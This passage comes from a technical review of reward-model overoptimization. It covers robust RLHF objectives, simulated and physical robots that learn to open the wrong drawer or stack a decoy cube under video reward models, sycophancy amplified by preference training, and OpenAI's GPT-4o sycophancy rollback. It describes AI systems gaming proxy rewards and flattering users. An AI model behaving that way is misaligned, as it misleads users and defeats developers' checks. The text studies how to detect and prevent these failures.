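| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
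| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Worst-case value came last, with a peak little more than half that of the soft regret method. But the two methods differ in more than their objective, because the soft method also spreads its correction and increases δ during training. The hard regret method is a closer match. It beat worst-case value by 0.38, which supports the case for regret, but it still fell short of plain GRPO and PPO. The gain over ordinary training therefore depends on the soft bonus and the growing δ, which Wang and colleagues tuned with the gold model.

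After the peaks, proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward of several methods leveled off or fell. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported that the regret method kept its lead late in training, when methods that simply optimize the proxy began to collapse. They also acknowledge that every method can deteriorate once the policy moves too far from its starting point. They published numbers only for the peak and showed the later losses only in plots.

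The proxy and gold reward models use different scales, so the difference between their columns is not the on-policy error. As usual, the evaluation cannot detect the gold model's own mistakes, and here the gold model was also used in setting δ.

### Relative concentrability

Wang and colleagues give a second argument for regret, based on how well the reward model's training data cover a policy's answers. This time the uncertainty set contains every true reward for which the proxy's average error is at most ε. The average is over a distribution μ, such as the answers in the training data.

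A policy's absolute concentrability, C(π), is the coverage coefficient with the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) replaced by its maximum. The policy's worst-case value is E_π[r] − ε C(π). The policy that maximizes this value has a regret of at most 2ε C(π\*), where π\* is the best policy under the true reward.

The relative concentrability between two policies π and β is the largest value of |β(y|x) − π(y|x)|/μ(y|x). The policy that minimizes worst-case regret has a true regret of at most 2ε times the largest relative concentrability between π\* and any β that is optimal for some reward in the set.

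The argument for regret is that exposure shared by two policies cancels out. Suppose an answer makes up 0.1% of the training data, 10% of one policy's answers and 11% of another's. The absolute ratios are 100 and 110, but the relative ratio is 10. An error in the answer's score changes both policies' rewards by almost the same amount, so it has little effect on the comparison between them.

The regret bound can be larger than the worst-case value bound, because β can concentrate on answers that π\* never gives. In the earlier example with good, neutral and exploit answers, let μ be the reference policy and ε the actual average error of 0.004, with no limit on the policy. The best policy always gives good answers, so C(π\*) is 10 and the bound for worst-case value is 0.08. The best policy under the proxy always gives the exploit. Its relative concentrability with π\* is 1,000, so the regret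 bound is 8.

The policies that the two objectives choose are just as far apart.

| Objective | Good | Exploit | True reward | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Worst-case regret | 25% | 75% | −0.50 | 1.50 |

The regret policy gives the exploit so often because an average error of 0.004 is also consistent with the exploit being worth 7, not just its proxy score of 3 or its true reward of −1. If it were worth 7, the cautious policy would miss out on nearly 6 in reward. The 25/75 mix has a regret of 1.5 whether the exploit is worth 7 or −1. This hedge makes sense if the reward model is as likely to underrate a rare answer as to overrate it, but training favors the overrated answers.

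Fiechtner and Blanchet discuss the related criticism that regret methods can become more optimistic as the uncertainty set grows. They reply that the response to greater uncertainty should depend on how much there is to gain or lose, and that a newsvendor who buys papers cheaply is right to order more. For a reward model, the equivalent question is whether a missed improvement is as bad as a harmful answer, and the uncertainty set doesn't contain that information.

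### Worst-case value as a forecast

An objective that works poorly for training can still forecast true reward well. In the same example, E_π[r] − ε C(π) equals the true reward of every policy in the earlier tables of exponential tilts. At β = 0.25, the proxy reward is 2.92 and C is about 962, which gives 2.92 − 3.85 = −0.93. The match is exact because all the error is in one kind of answer, which is also the one that training made most common. If the error were spread over several kinds of answer, the true reward would usually be higher than the forecast.

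The forecast is far less useful at the distances in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The largest ratio between two policies' probabilities is at least the exponential of their KL divergence. At 32.5 nats, C is therefore at least 10¹⁴ when μ is the reference policy, and the forecast would allow an error 10¹⁴ times the average. The unweighted version, E_π[r] − δ max π_i, is weak for a different reason, because it subtracts the same amount from a policy that always gives a good answer as from one that always gives an exploit.

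The benchmark tested neither forecast, because it compared ways of training one small policy rather than reward models with different worst-case values. Wang and colleagues varied only one measure of reward-model error, accuracy. They repeated the comparison with the proxy before fine-tuning, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, and with a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2%. Overoptimization was most visible with the least accurate proxy. The gold rewards of PPO, GRPO, the ensembles and both robust methods were closer together with the most accurate one.

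## A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Training can make a specific failure more common even while the true reward rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained simulated robots against reward models that score video, and counted how often a robot performed the right action on the wrong object. In the main experiment, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. After training, its success rate and the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead had both risen by almost the same amount.

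Developers usually trust such a reward model if it separates successes from failures and the success rate rises during training. Both were true in this case.

### Reward models for robots

A robot reward model takes camera images and a written instruction and scores how well the robot carried out the instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboReward-8B, which grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 4-billion-parameter model trained on over a million recordings of robots and people. This model estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame.

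Liang and colleagues had noticed that RoboReward often gave top scores to a robot that picked up the wrong object. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) also reports that RoboReward-8B gave full marks to a robot that put an egg on a pot when the instruction named an onion. To prevent this kind of error, Robometer's training included videos paired with the instruction for a different task, with a target of zero progress.

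Some evidence supports checking accuracy. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of policies trained with it. But most of these reward models were snapshots of one model at different stages of training, so they probably differed mainly in overall quality, like Wen and colleagues' ten models with flipped labels. Lee and colleagues also measured only success, so they couldn't have detected a rise in one kind of failure.

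### Success and wrong-object failures rose together

The drawer task runs in a physics simulator that tracks every object's position. The reward models are not given these positions. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if it does not succeed and the upper drawer, which starts partly open, moves more than 20 mm further.

The robot uses a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into short sequences of movements. The policy had learned only from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and failed by acting on the wrong object 14.1% of the time.

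Luo and colleagues trained the robot with PPO on 5,040 attempts per run. Five runs used Robometer's success probability at the end of the attempt as the reward, and five control runs used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tried RoboReward-8B and Robometer's published training recipe, which combines progress estimates with a penalty for each step until Robometer detects success. They then repeated the comparison on a second drawer layout, starting from a policy already trained against both reward models.

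| Starting policy | Reward | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Demonstrations only | RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Demonstrations only | Robometer's recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Demonstrations only | Simulator's measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Already trained on both | Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
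| Already trained on both | Simulator's measure | 3 | +13.3 | −1.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased in every Robometer run from the first starting policy. The small changes in the control runs were within the margin of error. Since the robot, task and training method were the same, the choice of reward caused the difference.

Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. Across all eight runs, training with Robometer led to a wrong-object failure rate 8.3 points higher than the control's and a success rate 4.5 points lower, each with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Robometer therefore delivered about 70% of the true reward's gain in success, and a developer without the control would have seen only an improvement.

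Successes and wrong-object failures both increased, mainly by replacing attempts that had achieved little. The researchers compared the same test scenarios before and after the five Robometer runs on the second layout. Across those runs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The team ran the first starting policy, three of the Robometer policies and three of the control policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per group.

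| Policy on the physical robot | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained against Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The last two rates of wrong-object failure differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Each Robometer policy made 9 to 11 such failures in 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each control policy.

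### Why a high AUROC hid the problem

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so it is a form of pairwise accuracy. It ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

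This figure averages over different kinds of failure. If wrong-object failures make up a share λ of all failures, then

AUROC = λ A_W + (1 − λ) A_N,

where A_W is the AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures and A_N is the AUROC against all other failures. The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those were wrong-object failures, so λ is 0.17. A_N was 0.914, but A_W was only 0.539, hardly better than chance. The weighted average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

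Wrong-object failures have little weight in the overall AUROC, so it is a poor measure of how well a model detects them. If every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the AUROC would still have been 0.76. On the second layout, Robometer tended to score wrong-object failures above successes (A_W = 0.372) and still had an AUROC of 0.813.

Rescoring the same videos with other instructions showed that Robometer detected the wrong kind of task but not the wrong drawer. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, nearly all scores fell to about 0.01. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on examples of the same action applied to another object in the scene.

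### When an outcome becomes more common

The exponential tilt explains why both outcomes grew. Group the policy's attempts by outcome, and let p₀(c) be the share of outcome c before training. Because the tilt weights each attempt by exp(r/β), the new share is

p_β(c) = p₀(c) × E₀[exp(r/β) | c] / E₀[exp(r/β)],

where E₀ is an average over the starting policy's attempts. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to 1/β, the strength of optimization, gives

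rate of change of log p_β(c) = E_β[r | c] − E_β[r].

Both averages on the right are taken under the tilted policy, so an outcome becomes more common when its mean reward is above the overall mean. Under weak optimization, 1/β is close to zero and the averages are those of the starting policy, which developers can measure before training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for chatbots that agree with a user's false beliefs.

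On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The many other failures averaged about 0.18, which kept the overall mean low. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored far above that mean, so both became more common, even though wrong-object failures scored slightly lower than successes.

As optimization gets stronger, each outcome's mean score moves toward that outcome's highest scores, and the overall mean rises. Eventually the outcome with the highest scores replaces the others. In the earlier example with good, neutral and exploit answers, good answers and exploits both became more common at first. Good answers began to decline just beyond β = 0.5, when the average proxy reward passed their own score of 1.

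Luo and colleagues also observed this second stage. On the second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts out of 20,992 were wrong-object failures. In separate experiments, they froze the network and trained only a choice among 24 fixed noise sequences, which allowed much stronger optimization. In one such run with GRPO, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. In this case, the developer would have seen the problem in the success rate.

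The main experiment stayed in the first stage even though the policy changed a lot. Its KL divergence from the starting policy was about 2.5 nats per decision, or roughly 180 nats over the 75 decisions in an attempt. At that radius, a KL-based robust error is practically the worst-case error. But most of this divergence comes from details of the robot's movement that don't affect the result. The distribution over the three outcomes (success, wrong-object failure and other failure) shifted by only about 0.1 nats, which may be why a rule for weak optimization worked.

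### Three stacking placements

The overall mean is the right comparison only if outcomes are interchangeable. In a second task, where they weren't, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. Stacking the decoy counted as a wrong-object failure.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the decoy half the time. It mostly chose a cube by position, so swapping the two cubes hardly changed which position it picked from. Training could shift this preference, replacing stacks of the right cube with stacks of the decoy, or the reverse, so the mean scores of those two outcomes were the ones to compare.

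When the decoy was nearly the same red as the correct cube, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube came from the second position. The researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase with the decoy in that position, but not after the cubes were swapped. In a third placement, the decoy was in the second position but was blue in half the attempts. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, so the average over both colors favored the correct cube.

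All three predictions, made before training, were correct. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first placement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two, where success reached 88% and 84%.

### Nine predictions

Luo and colleagues based a check on this condition. A developer runs the starting policy once, labels and scores the attempts, and compares the mean score of wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they compete with. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, while a single training run took 5,040. In the table, "competitors" are all attempts for the drawer task, and stacks of the right cube for the stacking task. The last column is the change in wrong-object failures minus the change under the true reward.

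| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong-object | Mean score, competitors | Predicted increase | Wrong-object rate, before and after | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (afterwards) | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (afterwards) | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
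| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, red decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

The rule was right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. Its accuracy depends on comparing failures with the right competing behavior. In two of the stacking placements, wrong-object failures scored below stacks of the right cube but above the average attempt (0.52 against 0.34, and 0.45 against 0.30), so comparing them with all attempts would have given two false alarms. The researchers knew which comparison to use because they had studied how the policy chose a cube. A developer with an unfamiliar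 policy might not know.

Comparing failures only with successes can mislead in the other direction. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models and prompting setups on 1,117 videos of real robots. The failures they examined included wrong objects, wrong destinations and actions with no effect. Robometer scored few of these as high as the median completed attempt, so it is one of the better models by that test. But on the drawer task, a failure only had to score above the average attempt to become more common.

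### Predicting the size of the change

The score gap predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. Wrong-object failures rose equally under Robometer's recipe and its plain success probability, although the gap was 0.07 for the first and 0.29 for the second. One reason is that the two rewards use different scales. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) forecasts changes in language models using the covariance between outcome and reward, which is the gap multiplied by the outcome's current share.

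The experiments with 24 noise sequences allowed a more exact test, because the researchers could estimate the average score and outcome rates of each sequence. Across 26 settings, the changes calculated from the tilt had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with those in success. But the researchers set the strength of the tilt using the reward gain that each run actually reached, which isn't known before training.

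The simple score gap needs no such information. Across the five drawer settings with Robometer, its correlation with the measured rise in wrong-object failures was 0.80, compared with 0.10 for the starting AUROC of successes against wrong-object failures. The gap did better here even than an AUROC restricted to the relevant failure, but five settings are too few to establish a difference.

### Putting the other objects back

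The rule also suggests a repair, removing the credit a robot earns by moving an object that the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the saved state at each of the eight frames and put the unnamed objects back in their original positions. They then re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer. In the new images, an attempt that opened only the upper drawer looked like one that had opened nothing.

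On the drawer task, three runs with this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly matching the control. On the stacking task, the three trained policies never stacked the decoy in 128 attempts each, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the policies trained with the re-rendered reward had a wrong-object rate of 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

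Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, made the policy much worse. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes on the drawer task, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm, and training with this rule reduced the successes to 25.

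The repair works without outcome labels but requires a simulator that can restore and edit a scene. It can't correct the score of a robot that puts the right object in the wrong place, because the instruction names that object, so the repair leaves it where the robot put it.

### What the check requires

Someone has to name the failure before running the check. Averaging over all failures would have missed this one, and the method doesn't identify which kinds of failure to separate. The check also needs labeled attempts. A simulator can label them automatically, but with a physical robot a person has to watch the videos. Labeling a few hundred attempts once is feasible, but labeling thousands in every training run is the work that a learned reward is supposed to avoid.

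The failure must also occur often enough to measure. Wrong-object failures occurred in 14% to 20% of the starting policies' simulated attempts. A much rarer failure, like the exploit in the three-answer example, could easily not occur in a few hundred attempts.

The evidence comes from only two tasks, with one to eight full training runs for each reward and starting policy or placement. The drawer task may also have made the failure unusually easy to produce, because the upper drawer started partly open.

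Training can also produce behavior that the starting policy never showed, which reweighting old attempts can't predict. On the second drawer layout, with a reward from a classifier trained to recognize success, the tilt predicted that success would rise by 33 points, but it rose by 16. For Robometer on the first layout, the tilt predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, but the rise averaged 10.2 points across the eight runs. Even these predictions used the reward gain measured after training.

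## Sycophancy in chat models

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. Since a chatbot should confirm correct claims, Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the probability that a model endorses a false belief expressed in the user's message. By the same rule as in the drawer task, weak optimization increases agreement with a false belief if answers that agree have a higher mean score than answers that correct it.

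### Strong optimization and rare high scores

With only two kinds of answer, the earlier formula for an outcome's share after training takes a simple form. For one prompt, let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over correcting ones. The exponential tilt changes the share of agreeing answers by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

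The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so a biased reward has little effect at first on questions where the model already corrects users reliably.

The direction can reverse as β falls, because the highest scores come to dominate. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the rest score 5. Agreeing answers have a much higher mean score, so weak optimization makes agreement more common. But once β is below about 0.96, the few excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and agreement becomes rarer than before training, the opposite of what a comparison of mean scores would predict.

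### Bias in preference labels

Optimization amplifies a bias already in the reward model, and Shapira and colleagues trace that bias to the annotators' choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference between two answers equals the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first to the second. Averaging this difference over all pairs of an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user gives the difference between the two groups' mean scores. If the reward model fits the annotators perfectly, this equals their average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer.

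Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections even when their average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their mean score is 0.09 lower than that of corrections, so weak optimization would reduce agreement.

Real reward models fit annotators imperfectly. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted win probabilities on these mixed pairs, and suppose that the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Shapira and colleagues proved that the difference in mean scores is at least the annotators' average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the subtracted term is 0.22. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time in every mixed pair, their log-odds are 0.24, so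 the reward model must give agreeing answers a higher mean score.

When human labelers prefer responses that agree with them, accuracy benchmarks that use their labels as the truth count the same preference in a reward model as correct. A reward model that fits the labels better reproduces this bias more faithfully, so low error on these benchmarks is a bad sign for sycophancy.

Annotators might favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are then most likely to share the false belief.

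Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the bias in three public preference datasets, using a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons where the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
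|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, judging as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is legitimate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The 23-point gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. The overall gaps are larger in the two datasets where raters had written the prompt themselves or pretended they had. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their instructions and in the kinds of claims users made.

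### Reward scores for false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the chatbot's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate.

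Each of the three reward models gave agreeing answers the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The true rate of bias may be different, because the two sets of instructions also produce different styles, and a reward model might score the more encouraging one higher whatever its content. Agreement also isn't always an error on these prompts. In one published example, the user asks the chatbot for its favorite color and suggests blue.

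The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher and applied best-of-n to a separate 8-billion-parameter model. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as predicted. The researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select the answers, so the test mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's answers also holds for another's. A PPO-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter model was also more sycophantic than the original, but that comparison pooled all the prompts, so it doesn't test the predicted direction.

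Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied three sycophancy benchmarks to three open model families after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that even models without any fine-tuning defer to a claim in the prompt. Those models mostly keep their answer when a user objects to it, whereas every fine-tuned version changes its answer more often.

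These mixed results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' rule that training reduces sycophancy whenever corrections score higher than sycophantic responses. The three model families that Yang and colleagues studied learned directly from preference comparisons, so they provide little evidence about rewards based on users' ratings.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty multiplies the weight of those answers in the exponential tilt by exp(−λ/β). Agreement stays at its original rate if this factor makes m₁ equal to m₀, which gives

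λ = β log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is already the smaller. Under weak optimization, λ is approximately the difference in mean scores. The researchers proved that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the one trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. It leaves the relative probabilities of any two agreeing answers, or any two corrections, unchanged.

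The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. Training could exploit the detector's mistakes, for example through answers that endorse a belief only by implication. Shapira and colleagues did not test the method, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting an agreement score. The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing. If most of it is present before preference training, as in Yang and colleagues' models, most of it would remain.

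### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

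OpenAI's shorter account from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the later account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no reward scores, weights or error measurements to support it.

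Before release, offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group who tried it in A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, seemed to like it. But some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process. It released the model because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

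For the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test had preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss it.

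After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models before release.

### Why user approval could not reveal the problem

An advantage of the A/B test over a fixed benchmark was that it measured reactions to the trained model's own answers. But it measured users' approval, which the update had also started to reward. Training on approval should raise approval whether or not the answers improve, so a good result couldn't show whether the answers had improved.

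*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar outcome in another live chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers users would mark with a "Love" reaction, then trained versions of the chatbot with different weights on its score. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the highest weight raised the rate of these reactions by 28%. When the researchers read its answers, they noticed that it had also begun to end conversations unnecessarily.

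It is also unknown how much harm the GPT-4o update did. OpenAI didn't publish how often the model gave sycophantic answers before or after the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these can't be attributed to the update, which was in use for only a few days. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

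### Whether reward scores would have given a warning

OpenAI could have collected the previous model's answers to prompts that invite flattery or false agreement, labeled the sycophantic ones, and scored all the answers with the new combination of rewards. This check could have revealed an interaction between changes that looked safe separately. The difference in mean score between sycophantic and other answers under a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the differences under each reward.

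For example, suppose that the primary signal scores sycophantic answers 0.5 lower than other answers on average, while user feedback scores them 0.3 higher. Adding the feedback at full weight changes the difference to −0.2. Halving the weight of the primary signal, without adding feedback, changes it to −0.25. Making both changes gives +0.05, and sycophantic answers become more common. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's explanation has this form.

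Evidence from another company makes it plausible that user feedback and a trained reward model differ in this way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Sycophantic validation was the most common way in which beliefs were at risk. All three kinds of conversation received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The paper also used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers of these kinds. This didn't substantially change the rate of harmful answers. The ratings applied to whole conversations, however, so they don't show how users would have rated a less sycophantic answer.

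The most direct evidence that scores predict sycophancy after training comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They searched for values that made an automated judge prefer sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and selected 20. For each value, they used GRPO to train one 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge told to emphasize the value and another against a judge told to favor its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models whose judge emphasized the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models whose judge favored the opposite. This average difference of 3 points was up from 0.3 at step 10, and the difference had the predicted sign for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

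This experiment supports checking scores before training, but it was run under favorable conditions. The researchers had looked for the values most likely to produce the effect, and some of the judges' instructions came close to requiring it. For example, the instructions for social harmony told judges to reward avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

The check would also have needed a sensible threshold for raising a warning. Shapira and colleagues found that ordinary reward models gave higher scores to agreement on about a third of prompts, so some such prompts would not have been alarming. A large increase in their share from the previous reward to the new one would have been more informative. To show that the check would have worked, OpenAI would need to publish scores for the same labeled answers under both rewards and the rate of sycophancy in both trained models.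 Training runs that made each change separately would show whether the reward was responsible. Scores and outcomes from earlier updates would show how often the check gives false alarms.

Reward scores could also have missed the effect of memory, which OpenAI believes made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini, without any further training. A sycophancy test on the finished model, with memory switched on, would have covered this effect as well. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Testing the finished model requires no reward scores, but developers can do it only after paying for the training.

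## Forecasting training runs from samples taken beforehand

Comparing mean scores, as in the drawer task, shows whether a specific outcome will become more common. The same approach works for anything a developer can measure on an answer, including its length, formatting and true reward. In November 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used it in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* to predict how a policy would respond to a change in its reward model. They finalized their forecasts before starting 54 reinforcement learning runs.

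### From a score gap to a covariance

Let f(x, y) be any measurable feature of an answer, such as its number of headers. A training update turns the policy π into π′ and multiplies each answer's probability by w = π′(y|x)/π(y|x). Reweighting gives E_π′[f] = E_π[w f], and w averages 1 under π, so

E_π′[f] − E_π[f] = E_π[w f] − E_π[w] E_π[f] = Cov_π(w, f).

George Price published this identity in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained by a method like GRPO. The researchers rewarded only correct answers to arithmetic questions, but the prompts included a hint from the user. Summed over 100 updates, the covariances came within 0.016 of the measured change in how often the model followed wrong hints. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026)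 introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

The identity is exact, but w depends on the updated policy, so it can only explain a change after training. Forecasting the change requires replacing w with something known before training. A small step toward the exponential tilt multiplies each probability by exp(ηr) and renormalizes, where η is the step size. Then w is approximately 1 + η(r − E_π[r]), and the feature's mean changes by about η Cov_π(f, r).

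Now suppose that developers replace one reward model with another, and let Δr be the new score minus the old one. The two runs start to differ by η Cov_π(f, Δr) per step. Over a longer period, the forecast is

difference in average f ≈ κ × the average over prompts of Cov(f, Δr).

Early in training, the coefficient κ is about η times the number of steps. It would be 1/β if the policy reached the optimum of KL-penalized training and the edit were small. Computing the covariance requires only answers from the current policy and their scores under both reward models.

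The covariance has to be computed within each prompt, because training shifts probability only between answers to the same prompt. If questions about cooking tend to get both long answers and high scores, that alone does not make training lengthen the policy's answer to any one of them.

For a yes/no outcome c with frequency p, f is 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. The average of f × r is then p E[r | c], so

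Cov(f, r) = p (E[r | c] − E[r]).

This is the outcome's frequency times its score gap. A rare outcome with a large gap therefore still grows slowly at first.

### A local test of harm

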